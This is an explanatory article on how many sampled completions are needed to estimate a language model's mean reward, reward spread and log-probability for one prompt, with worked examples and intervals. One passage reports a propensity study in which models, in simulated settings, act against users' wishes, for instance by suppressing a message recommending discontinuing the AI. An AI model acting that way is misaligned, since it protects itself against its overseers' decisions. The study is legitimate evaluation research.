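# Estimating reward and log-probability for a single prompt from sampled completions: how many samples are enough

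## What is being estimated, and why can it only be sampled?

A large language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. One full continuation is called a completion. In ordinary use the model chooses the continuation partly at random, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different completions, and one may be right and the other wrong. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over completions. Many questions about models are about this distribution, such as how often the model solves a given problem, how much the quality of its answers varies, and how predictable its wording is.

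Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a modern model, so people sample n completions of the prompt and estimate the quantities from those. The typical error depends on n, the quantity being estimated and the formula used. Most of the theory is classical statistics, but the quantities are sometimes unusual enough that habits from opinion polls or coin tosses can be misleading.

### Building one completion, and counting all of them

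Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of how a model generates a completion. The model reads the prompt and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities given the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special end-of-sequence token, which ends the completion.

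The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, including the end token. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the completion has probability 0.09. With hundreds of tokens the product becomes very small, so people add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. This sum is the completion's log-probability, measured in nats.

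With 50,000 possible tokens at each position, a completion of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph, can be any of 50,000^100 sequences, or about 8 × 10^469. By the eighteenth token, the number of possible sequences already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) make the same comparison in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. Without a limit on length, the set of completions is infinite. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes an average over completions as nested sums, one for each token position, so each additional position multiplies the work by the size of the vocabulary.

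Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish with negligible probability, but even the plausible ones are far too many to go through. If the model gives equal probability to four tokens at each position and zero to the other 49,996, then over 100 positions there are still 4^100 possible completions, about 10^60, all equally probable.

For some simpler models, a program can compute certain averages exactly without listing every string. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give the examples of probabilistic finite-state automata and context-free grammars, whose rigid structure lets the program reuse calculations across strings. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, see no reason to expect a comparable algorithm for neural language models.

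The log-probability of any one completion can be computed exactly, and for a sampled completion this takes almost no extra work, because the model already calculated the token probabilities in order to draw the tokens. An average over all completions can't feasibly be computed exactly, because there are too many of them. For example, it is easy to calculate the chance that a model produces one particular 100-token proof, but calculating the chance that it produces a correct proof would require finding every phrasing of every correct proof and adding up their probabilities.

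### Four statistics for one prompt

Write P(y) for the probability of completion y, and r(y) for its reward, meaning the score that a checker, a judge or a reward model (a network trained to grade answers) gives it. Four numbers then summarise a prompt, with each sum running over all possible completions:

- mean reward = Σ P(y) · r(y)
- standard deviation of reward = √( Σ P(y) · (r(y) − mean reward)² )
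- mean log-probability = Σ P(y) · ln P(y)
- standard deviation of log-probability = √( Σ P(y) · (ln P(y) − mean log-probability)² )

When the reward is pass/fail, 1 or 0, the mean reward is the success probability p, and the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). The negative of the mean log-probability is the entropy of the completions, which measures how unpredictable the model is on this prompt. The standard deviation of the log-probability is zero when all the completions the model can produce are equally likely, and it grows as the distribution mixes likely completions with very unlikely ones.

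These are the true values, and they depend on both the model and its sampling settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, so changing it changes all four values. The link to entropy holds only if the log-probabilities are computed with the same settings as the draws.

### How wrong an estimate is

Imagine sampling n completions, computing an estimate, throwing the completions away and starting again, many times over. The estimates scatter. Their average minus the true value is the bias. Their variance, the average squared distance from their own average, measures the scatter, and its square root is the standard error. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and it splits exactly into two parts:

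mean squared error = bias² + variance

If a prompt has only three possible completions, we can compute all of this exactly. For example, the prompt might ask for the largest planet in one word, and a judge might give 2 points for a correct answer with a capital letter, 1 for a correct answer without one, and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Completion | Probability | Log-probability (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
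| Jupiter | 0.5 | −0.69 | 2 |
| jupiter | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1 |
| Saturn | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 |

The true mean reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The mean log-probability is −1.03 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

If we didn't know this and sampled n = 2 completions, their average reward would be 2 with probability 0.25, 1.5 with probability 0.30, 1 with probability 0.29, 0.5 with probability 0.12, and 0 with probability 0.04. The expected value of this average is 1.3, so its bias is zero. Its variance is 0.305, exactly half the variance of a single reward (0.61). Re and colleagues state the general rule that the average of n independent samples is unbiased and that its variance is the variance of one sample divided by n. The square-root law for the standard error follows from this rule.

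Estimates of the standard deviation are less reliable. Two common formulas divide the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 or by n before taking the square root. For two completions, the first gives the difference between the rewards divided by √2, and the second gives half the difference. Both estimates are too low on average, and both are zero whenever the two rewards agree, which happens 38% of the time here.

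| Estimate from two completions | True value | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.305 |
| Standard deviation of reward, dividing by n − 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.314 |
| Standard deviation of reward, dividing by n | 0.78 | 0.41 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0.275 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.03 | −1.03 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.066 |

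The two middle rows show that dividing by n nearly doubles the bias but lowers the mean squared error, because the estimates scatter less. Which method is better depends on whether somebody will average many such estimates, which cancels the scatter but not the bias, or rely on a single one. Both methods are in use. Scholten and colleagues, for example, divide by n in a score that adds twice the standard deviation to the mean.

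More completions shrink the bias in this example, but some biases remain however many are sampled. The usual cause is a cap on completion length. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) splits the error of its estimates into a sampling part, which shrinks as the numbers of prompts and completions grow, and a truncation part, which comes from cutting off long completions. Sampling a million truncated completions would give a very precise estimate for the truncated distribution, but the truncation error would remain.

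### Who needs these numbers

Evaluators score a model on a benchmark, which is a set of prompts with a scoring rule. The result varies for two reasons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them prediction noise, which comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise is the spread of reward on a single prompt.

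Many evaluations avoid prediction noise by always taking the most probable token, which gives each prompt a single answer, but that answer can be badly misleading. Scholten and colleagues tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove particular information from a trained model. The information seemed to be gone when they checked only the single answer, but much of it reappeared under ordinary random sampling, which is how users mostly get their answers.

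The problem is harder for people who measure misbehaviour, because the behaviour they look for is rare. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built 11 simulated settings in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They typically saw no cases in their first versions of the settings, and had to modify them to draw the behaviour out before they could study what influences it.

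If no sampled completion misbehaves, the model may never misbehave, or it may do so once in a hundred thousand completions, which is a lot of incidents for a model with millions of users. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* notes that for a sufficiently improbable outcome, the plain sample estimate will almost certainly be zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows why this matters in practice, since it offers its estimates of the probability of harmful output as a guide to deployment decisions.

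Training methods use the same statistics, usually with far fewer completions per prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, commonly includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained and original models give to the same text, averaged over the trained model's completions. Its true value is never negative, but Amini and colleagues note that the plain sample average can be, which is awkward for a penalty.

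Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the mean and standard deviation of reward to compute its update. For each prompt, it samples a group of n completions and scores them. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and it applies to every token of that completion. The update makes the tokens of completions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. In a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by n) is 0.43, so the correct completion gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as comparing several answers to one question. Older methods train a second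 network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. Zhou and colleagues explain that GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't need to train a critic. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 completions per prompt. Smaller groups give less accurate estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and those errors carry directly into the update.

### Two worked examples

The calculations use two invented prompts. Prompt A is an open-ended request whose completions a reward model grades. Its rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its log-probabilities have mean −150 and standard deviation 20 nats. If the completions run to about 100 tokens, that is an average of 1.5 nats per token, the same uncertainty as choosing between four or five equally likely tokens at every step. A completion with the average log-probability has a probability of about 7 × 10^−66, so in practice,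 the same one will never be sampled twice. A completion whose log-probability is one standard deviation (20 nats) higher than another's is nearly 500 million times as probable.

Prompt B represents a hard problem with a pass/fail checker and a success probability of 0.05. The true mean reward is therefore 0.05, and the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22, more than four times the mean. A sample of ten completions contains no passes about 60% of the time. The average reward of ten completions can never equal the true mean, because the nearest possible values are 0 and 0.1.

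## How close is the average reward of n completions to the true average?

As in the example with two completions, the average reward is unbiased for every n, and its variance is the variance of a single reward divided by n. The average is unbiased because the expected sum of n rewards is n times the true mean, and dividing by n gives the true mean.

The variances of independent draws add up. If σ is the standard deviation of a single reward, the sum of n rewards has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, and so:

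standard error = σ / √n

Halving the error takes four times as many completions, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

| n | Prompt A (σ = 1) | Pass/fail prompt with p = 0.5 (σ = 0.5) | Prompt B (σ ≈ 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
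| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Prompt B has the smallest absolute errors but the largest errors relative to the true mean. At n = 100, its standard error is still more than 40% of the true mean.

### What has to stay fixed

The evaluator has to choose n without looking at the rewards. If they instead sample prompt B until the first pass and report one divided by the number of completions, their estimate will average 0.16, about three times the true value.

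The draws also have to be independent. If every pair of rewards has correlation ρ, the average stays unbiased but its variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, the average of 100 completions has about the same variance as the average of 17 independent ones. Rewards could be correlated if a whole batch of completions shares a randomly chosen document or opening passage.

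The model must not change during sampling, which is hard to guarantee for a model behind a commercial interface. Ortin (2026) warns in *SafeLLM4SE* that a provider may update a model or its servers without changing the model's name, and recommends recording the date and exact version. If the success probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6 halfway through sampling, the average estimates 0.5, which is not the success probability of either version.

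Sampling settings can change the success rate on individual prompts even when they barely change the benchmark average. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25. Its average accuracy on a set of trivia questions only rose from 0.651 to 0.657, but the mean squared change in success rate per question was 0.021. With 100 completions per question at each temperature, sampling noise accounts for at most 0.005 of that, so the root-mean-square change in the true success rate was about 0.13.

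### From a margin of error to a number of completions

A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and the average of many independent rewards is approximately normal. The usual 95% margin of error is therefore 1.96 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 σ / margin)²

For pass/fail rewards, σ² = p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 0.5, so Yang and colleagues give p = 0.5 as the cautious assumption when p is unknown. Under that assumption, a margin of 0.1 requires about 96 completions, 0.05 about 384, and 0.01 about 9,600. Prompt A has twice the standard deviation, so it requires four times as many completions for the same margin.

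The formula predicts the required number of runs well on real data. Ortin ran a small coding model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, repeatedly on a benchmark of 164 programming problems until the 95% interval for its average score was at most 0.01 wide. Scores for full runs of the benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.0204. For that standard deviation, the formula predicts 64 runs, and the procedure stopped after 67.

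Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, the bound, which Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, states for a general range (this is a different Yang), becomes:

P(error ≥ margin) ≤ 2 exp(−2n · margin²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 185 completions for a margin of 0.1, 738 for 0.05 and about 18,400 for 0.01. These are nearly double the earlier numbers because the bound is loose. With 96 completions and p = 0.5, the chance of missing by 0.1 or more is about 5%, but the inequality only guarantees that it is below 29%. The guarantee reaches 5% at 185 completions, when the actual chance is under 1%.

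The gap widens as p moves away from 0.5, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards, not their spread. For a margin of 0.1 on prompt B, the normal formula gives 18 completions, while Hoeffding's inequality still gives 185. But the inequality holds for every n and every distribution within the range, whereas 18 completions of a hard prompt are too few for the normal approximation.

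### Intervals for a success probability

The textbook 95% interval, also called the Wald interval, is the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. The standard error is estimated from the same pass rate, which makes the interval unreliable near 0 and 1. If no completion passes, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. This happens 66% of the time with eight completions of prompt B. An evaluator who samples until the interval is narrow enough would then stop at once and treat the estimate as exact.

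A lopsided distribution also makes the normal approximation worse. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which Yang also quotes, limits the approximation's error in any cumulative probability to 0.4748 · κ/√n, where κ is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by σ³. At p = 0.5, κ is 1, so the error with 100 completions is at most 0.05. For prompt B, κ is about 4.2 and the limit is 0.2, which is too large to show that the approximation is accurate.

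Three common alternatives avoid the collapse at zero:

- The Wilson interval contains every p for which the observed pass rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this p would imply.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval works with exact binomial probabilities. It drops a value of p only if that value gives a chance below 2.5% of so many passes or more, or of so few or fewer.
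- The Beta-posterior interval starts from a prior distribution over p, usually one that treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s passes in n completions, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%.

The table shows the interval each of the four methods gives when one of eight completions passes. The last two columns show how often each method's interval contains the true p for samples of eight completions.

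| Method | Interval for 1 pass in 8 | Contains p when p = 0.5 | Contains p when p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.10 to 0.35 | 93% | 34% |
| Wilson | 0.02 to 0.47 | 93% | 94% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.003 to 0.53 | 99% | 99% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.03 to 0.48 | 93% | 94% |

The Wald interval includes negative probabilities and misses prompt B's true value two-thirds of the time. Even at n = 100, it contains that value only 88% of the time. Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, which makes its intervals wider. Wilson and the Beta posterior give narrower intervals and stay close to 95% coverage here, and Ortin uses Wilson for pass/fail results. But all of these intervals are very wide. After one pass in eight completions, p could plausibly be 0.03 or 0.45.

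### The Bayesian proposal in *Don't Pass@k*

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Beta posterior as the standard way to report evaluations. Pass@k, which many benchmarks report, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The paper cites a position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova as evidence that intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable below a few hundred data points, while Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior still work well.

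For a pass/fail prompt with s passes in n completions, one estimate of the pass rate is q = (s + 1)/(n + 2), with uncertainty √(q(1 − q)/(n + 3)). One pass in eight gives 0.20 ± 0.12, whereas the plain average is 0.125. For graded answers, the method adds one to the count of each grade and then weights the grades.

Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior, pulls the estimate towards 0.5. With eight completions, this reduces the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.020 for a prompt whose true average is near 0.5. For prompt B, it raises the average estimate from 0.05 to 0.14 and doubles the mean squared error. A uniform prior is therefore not a neutral choice when most prompts are very hard or very easy.

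A uniform prior doesn't change the rankings if all models answer the same questions the same number of times, because the Bayesian score is then the plain average, shrunk and shifted by the same amounts for every model. Hariri and colleagues prove this, so with a uniform prior their method adds only an estimate of uncertainty.

In one simulation, each model was a set of 30 biased coins standing for 30 questions. Two of the models had true average success rates of 0.608 and 0.6213. After 80 trials per question, the method's score ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time. The difference reached 1.645 standard errors (95% one-sided confidence) after about 199 trials per question, or almost 6,000 answers per model, and 1.96 standard errors after about 285 trials per question. Resolving a gap of little more than one percentage point therefore takes many samples, even when averaging over 30 questions.

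The prior can also contain real data. In another simulation, including results from an older version of a model improved the ranking of its successor when there were few new trials. With 16 old trials per question, the old results made the ranking worse once enough new trials had accumulated, because they biased the estimate.

They also ran real models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 trials per question. Within ten trials, the ranking by average score had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the final ranking. For a set of 11 models, the exact order settled after an average of 27 trials on one competition and 44 on another. The best version of pass@k needed 49 and 70. On AIME 2025, an American competition, the order didn't settle within 80 trials.

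The comparison with pass@k is somewhat unfair, because the reference ranking was based on average score over the same 80 trials. A method that estimates a different quantity will take longer to agree with that ranking, if it ever does. The instability on AIME doesn't depend on the choice of reference ranking, and it is a good reason to report ties. When Hariri and colleagues reported ties at 95% confidence, 20 models shared 11 distinct ranks on AIME.

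### Does the error level off?

Two studies chose n partly by looking for the point where the error curve flattens, and they arrived at different answers.

Yang and colleagues needed the true success rate of each question to test whether models can predict it. They used 100 completions per question because more gave diminishing returns, and they report a standard error of about 0.0056 for gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME. That is too small to be the error for a typical question, since a question with a success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 completions. They don't state what the figure averages over, but it would fit the mean success rate over the competition's 30 questions. If so, the typical error for one question is √30 times larger, or about 0.03.

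As a second check, they drew smaller subsets from 200 completions per question and recomputed their main metric, the mean squared difference between predicted and measured success rates. It was stable by n = 100. But the metric averages over at least 90 questions, so errors on individual questions largely cancel. The subsets also overlap. If they were drawn without replacement, averages from subsets of 100 would vary about 30% less than averages from fresh samples of 100.

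The metric also has a small bias, because squaring a noisy average adds the noise variance, p(1 − p)/n. This bias is at most 0.0025 at n = 100, and it is the same for every prediction method, so it doesn't change their rankings. Yang and colleagues show that subtracting an estimate of the variance removes the bias.

In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade photographs of university lecture boards from 1 to 10. They graded one photograph 5,000 times and drew subsets of increasing size. The scatter fell roughly as 1/√n, and they judged that the curve was practically flat at around 50 runs.

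In their published counts for readability, the model gave a 9 in 4,324 runs and an 8 in the other 676, so the standard deviation of a single score is 0.34. The standard error of the average is 0.108 for 10 runs, 0.048 for 50, 0.024 for 200 and 0.005 for 5,000. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the error, whether from 5 to 20 or from 50 to 200, so 50 is not a special threshold.

The curve looks flat because people plot it on ordinary axes. One extra completion lowers the standard error by a fraction of about 1/(2n), which is 1% at n = 50 and 0.5% at n = 100, and changes that small soon become invisible. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line. The fraction is the same for every prompt, so Prompt A's curve flattens in the same place as the readability curve, although its error at n = 50 is three times as large. The flattening therefore shows when extra completions start to seem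 not worth running, but the required n depends on σ and the margin. For readability, a margin of 0.1 takes 45 runs, so 50 was a sensible number for that photograph anyway.

### When a few completions dominate the average

The square-root law needs a finite σ, and it is useful only if a sample estimates σ reasonably well. Suppose a prompt asks for faster code and the reward is the speed-up. Each completion has a 99.9% chance of a reward of 1 and a 0.1% chance of a reward of 1,000, so the true mean is about 2 and σ is about 32. A sample of 100 completions misses the large reward 90% of the time, giving an average of exactly 1 and an estimated standard error of zero. The other samples average about 11 or more. The average is still unbiased, but almost no sample of this size has an average near 2. A margin of 0.2 would take about 96,000 completions.

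For skewed or heavy-tailed scores, Ortin recommends the median and the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the values. He also replaces the normal-theory interval with a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the observed values. The median is much more stable than the mean, but it doesn't estimate the average reward. In the speed-up example, the median is 1 however large the rare reward is. Bootstrapping doesn't help either if the sample contains no large reward.

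If rewards have a finite mean but infinite variance, the average still converges, but more slowly than the square-root law predicts. For example, if the chance of a reward above x falls as 1/x^1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many completions instead of four. This can't happen with pass/fail checks or fixed grading scales, because bounded rewards always have a finite variance. Capping an unbounded reward also makes its variance finite, but biases the estimate. In the speed-up example, a cap of 10 cuts σ to 0.28 and lowers the true mean from 2 to 1.01.

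### Noise and bias in the judge

If the judge is itself a language model, it may give the same completion different grades on different occasions. Let τ be the standard deviation of those repeated grades. With j independent grades for each completion, the variance of the average reward becomes:

(σ² + τ²/j) / n

For prompt A with τ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.112 with 100 completions graded once each. Grading each completion five times lowers it to 0.102, and further regrading cannot lower it below 0.100. Grading 500 different completions once each would give 0.050. Regrading makes sense mainly when a completion costs much more than a grade. The best number of grades per completion, j, is τ/σ times the square root of the ratio of a completion's cost to a grade's cost. If a completion costs 16 times as much as a grade, the best j here is 2.

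If each completion is graded once, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the judge's noise, because the spread of the observed rewards already includes it. Grading one completion 50 times shouldn't be counted as n = 50, because it gives a precise estimate of that completion's grade but almost no information about the others.

Unlike sampling error, systematic error doesn't shrink as n grows. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer to prompt B and also 4% of the wrong ones. The measured pass rate then converges to 0.088 instead of the true 0.05. Beyond about 56 completions, this bias is larger than the standard error. With 10,000 completions, the 95% interval runs from 0.082 to 0.094, which is narrow but excludes the true value. The Bayesian interval has the same problem, and Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct a badly specified grading scheme.

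The lecture-board study shows that a stable average can still be inaccurate. Hirschenberger and colleagues had four people rate 100 of the photographs and compared their ratings with Claude's scores, averaged over 50 runs per image. For readability, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the average human rating, while each person's correlation with the other three averaged 0.45. For the organisation of the board, the figures were 0.12 and 0.40. Some of the disagreement arose because the raters didn't agree very well among themselves. But Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.45 on organisation with the same raters and photographs, so much of the shortfall there came from Claude's grading. More than 50 runs per image would hardly have reduced that shortfall.

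## How well do n completions show the spread of rewards?

The spread of rewards is harder to estimate than the average. The sample standard deviation underestimates the true spread on average, and its error depends on the shape of the reward distribution as well as its width. On a hard pass/fail prompt, it is often zero. Any margin of error for an average reward and any GRPO update depend on the sample standard deviation.

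### Why dividing by n − 1 doesn't quite fix the bias

Evaluators don't know the true mean μ, so they measure distances from the sample average r̄ instead. This makes the distances too small, because r̄ sits in the middle of the sampled rewards wherever μ is:

Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² = Σ(rᵢ − μ)² − n(r̄ − μ)²

The sum of squared distances from μ has expected value nσ². The subtracted term has expected value σ², because the variance of the average is σ²/n. The left-hand side has expected value (n − 1)σ², so dividing it by n − 1 gives the true variance on average. This holds for any reward distribution with a finite variance. Dividing by n gives only (n − 1)/n of the true variance on average.

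Taking the square root brings a bias back. Write s for the standard deviation computed with n − 1. The variance of s is the average of s² minus the square of the average of s, and the average of s² is σ², so:

average of s = √(σ² − variance of s)

The average of s is below σ unless s is the same in every sample. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the square-root curve bends downwards, the average of several numbers' square roots is at most the square root of the numbers' average. For example, if s² is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, s² averages 1 but s averages only about 0.71.

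For normally distributed rewards there is an exact formula, in which Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions:

average of s = σ · √(2/(n − 1)) · Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

The table gives the results as multiples of the true standard deviation.

| n | Average estimate, dividing by n − 1 | Average estimate, dividing by n | Standard error, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
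| 4 | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0.389 |
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.903 | 0.262 |
| 16 | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.181 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.089 |

The standard error of the sample standard deviation is close to σ/√(2(n − 1)), which is 0.267σ at n = 8. Dividing by n − 1 in the variance leaves a bias of about σ/(4n) in the standard deviation. This bias shrinks faster than the standard error as n grows, so it hardly matters for a single prompt.

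Prompt A has normal rewards with a true standard deviation of 1. With eight completions, the sample standard deviation s averages 0.965 and falls between 0.49 and 1.51 in 95% of samples. The 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.66 to 2.04 times s. For two such prompts with eight completions each, the difference in spread is significant at the 5% level only if one sample standard deviation is more than 2.2 times the other. Estimating the spread to within 10% takes about 193 completions, and estimating it to within 5% takes about 770.

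### Other denominators, and averages over many prompts

Hjort and Fenstad (1995), in *Second order asymptotics for the number of times an estimator is more*, list denominators that suit different goals when the data are normal. Dividing by n − 1 makes the variance estimate unbiased, and dividing by about n − 3/2 does the same for the standard deviation. Dividing by about n − 1/2 minimizes the mean squared error of the standard deviation. They also propose minimizing the number of sample sizes at which the estimate misses by more than some small margin, as the sample grows one observation at a time. For the standard deviation, n − 5/6 achieves this, although they don't claim that this criterion is more natural than the others.

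For a single prompt, the choice of denominator makes almost no difference. At n = 8 on prompt A, the root-mean-square error is between 0.262 and 0.272 for all of these denominators and for n.

This bias matters more when standard deviations are averaged over many prompts. With eight completions per prompt and prompts like A, the bias exceeds the standard error of the average once there are more than 56 prompts. If the formula divides by n instead of n − 1, this happens with only seven prompts. Dividing by n − 3/2 removes nearly all of the bias for normal rewards (at n = 8, the average estimate is 1.001 times the true value), but not for other distributions. A safer option is to average the variances, computed with n − 1, and then take the square root. This gives the root-mean-square spread, which is higher than the average standard deviation if the spread differs between prompts.

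Noise in the judge's grades, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the judge's repeated grades for a completion of prompt A have a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread of single grades converges to √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 instead of 1. An evaluator can correct for this by having the judge grade each completion twice. Half the average squared difference between the two grades is an unbiased estimate of the judge's variance, and the evaluator subtracts this estimate from the variance of the single grades.

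### Heavy tails

For other distributions, the error depends on the kurtosis K, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by σ⁴. For large n:

standard error of s ≈ (σ/2) · √((K − 1)/n)

A normal distribution has K = 3, which gives a standard error of σ/√(2n), almost the same as the formula above. Rewards spread evenly over an interval have K = 1.8, which makes the standard error 37% smaller than in the normal case. A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model of moderately heavy tails, has K = 9. Its standard error is twice that of the normal case and its bias is four times as large, so it takes four times as many completions to get the same margin.

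The speed-up prompt, with its 0.1% chance of a reward of 1,000, has K ≈ 998. By this formula, estimating its standard deviation to within 10% would take about 96,000 completions.

An evaluator can't detect any of this from a small sample. The kurtosis of eight numbers can't be higher than 6.14, whatever distribution they come from, and it reaches that maximum when seven values are equal and one is different.

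### Pass/fail rewards

With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a completion passes, so p alone determines it. If k of n completions pass, the sample standard deviation, dividing by n, is √(k(n − k))/n. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out how this estimate behaves at the group sizes used in training.

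A unanimous group, in which every completion passes or every completion fails, has a standard deviation of zero. Its probability is:

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

For prompt B at n = 8, this is 66%. The other possible estimates are no better:

| Passes in 8 completions of prompt B | Probability | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.43 |
| 3 or more | 0.6% | 0.48 or 0.50 (except for 6 or more passes, which almost never happen) |

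The true standard deviation of the rewards is 0.22, and no sample of eight completions gives an estimate near it. The estimates average 0.117, or 54% of the true value. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n raises the average only to 58%.

An approximation shows how this ratio depends on n and p. The estimate is the curve √(x(1 − x)) evaluated at the observed pass rate x. The curve bends downwards, so scatter in x lowers the average by about half the curvature times the variance of x. The curvature at p is 1/(4(p(1 − p))^1.5) and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the resulting shortfall by the true value gives:

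average estimate / true value ≈ 1 − 1/(8np(1 − p))

Bay and Yearick also computed the exact ratio by summing over all possible numbers of passes. The table below gives their results for three targets, with the approximation's result for 95% in the last column. The numbers are the same for p and 1 − p.

| p | n for 90% of the true spread | n for 95% | n for 99% | Approximate n for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
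| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 14 | 61 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 36 | 144 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 69 | 273 | 53 |

The approximation is good when n is large and p is moderate. For prompt B (p = 0.05) at n = 8, it gives 0.67, while the exact ratio is 0.54. The approximation relies on the observed pass rate usually falling near p, but with eight completions the nearest possible rates to 0.05 are 0 and 0.125. For p = 0.01 and n = 8, it gives −0.58, although a ratio of standard deviations cannot be negative; the exact value is 0.26.

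These sample sizes remove most of the bias, but a single estimate can still be inaccurate. For large n, the standard error of the estimated spread is about |1 − 2p|/(2√n). With 69 completions of prompt B, that is 0.054, a quarter of the true spread. At p = 0.5, the formula gives zero. The spread peaks there and changes little with small changes in p, so even a poor estimate of p gives a good estimate of the spread.

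No formula removes the bias, because the expected value of any estimate from n pass/fail results is a polynomial in p, and √(p(1 − p)) is not. For a single prompt, it is better to convert an interval for p into an interval for the spread. If all eight completions fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval for p runs from 0 to 0.37, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.48 for the standard deviation. A sample standard deviation of zero is therefore weak evidence that the true spread is small.

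### The spread as a factor in the GRPO update

Bay and Yearick show that the group's standard deviation also sets the strength of a GRPO update. Their proof uses the score of a completion, which is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Moving the parameters in the direction of the score makes that completion more likely.

Write σ̂ for the group's standard deviation, dividing by n. If k of the n completions pass, each pass has advantage (n − k)/(nσ̂) and each fail has advantage −k/(nσ̂). GRPO multiplies each score by its advantage and averages over the group, which gives:

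update = [k(n − k)/(n²σ̂)] · (average score of passes − average score of fails)

The fraction k(n − k)/n² is σ̂², so the bracket simplifies to σ̂:

update = σ̂ · (average score of passes − average score of fails)

For a group of eight, the factor is 0.50 with four passes, 0.33 with one, and zero if all eight pass or all eight fail. Without GRPO's division, the factor would be σ̂² instead. The division also changes the training objective.

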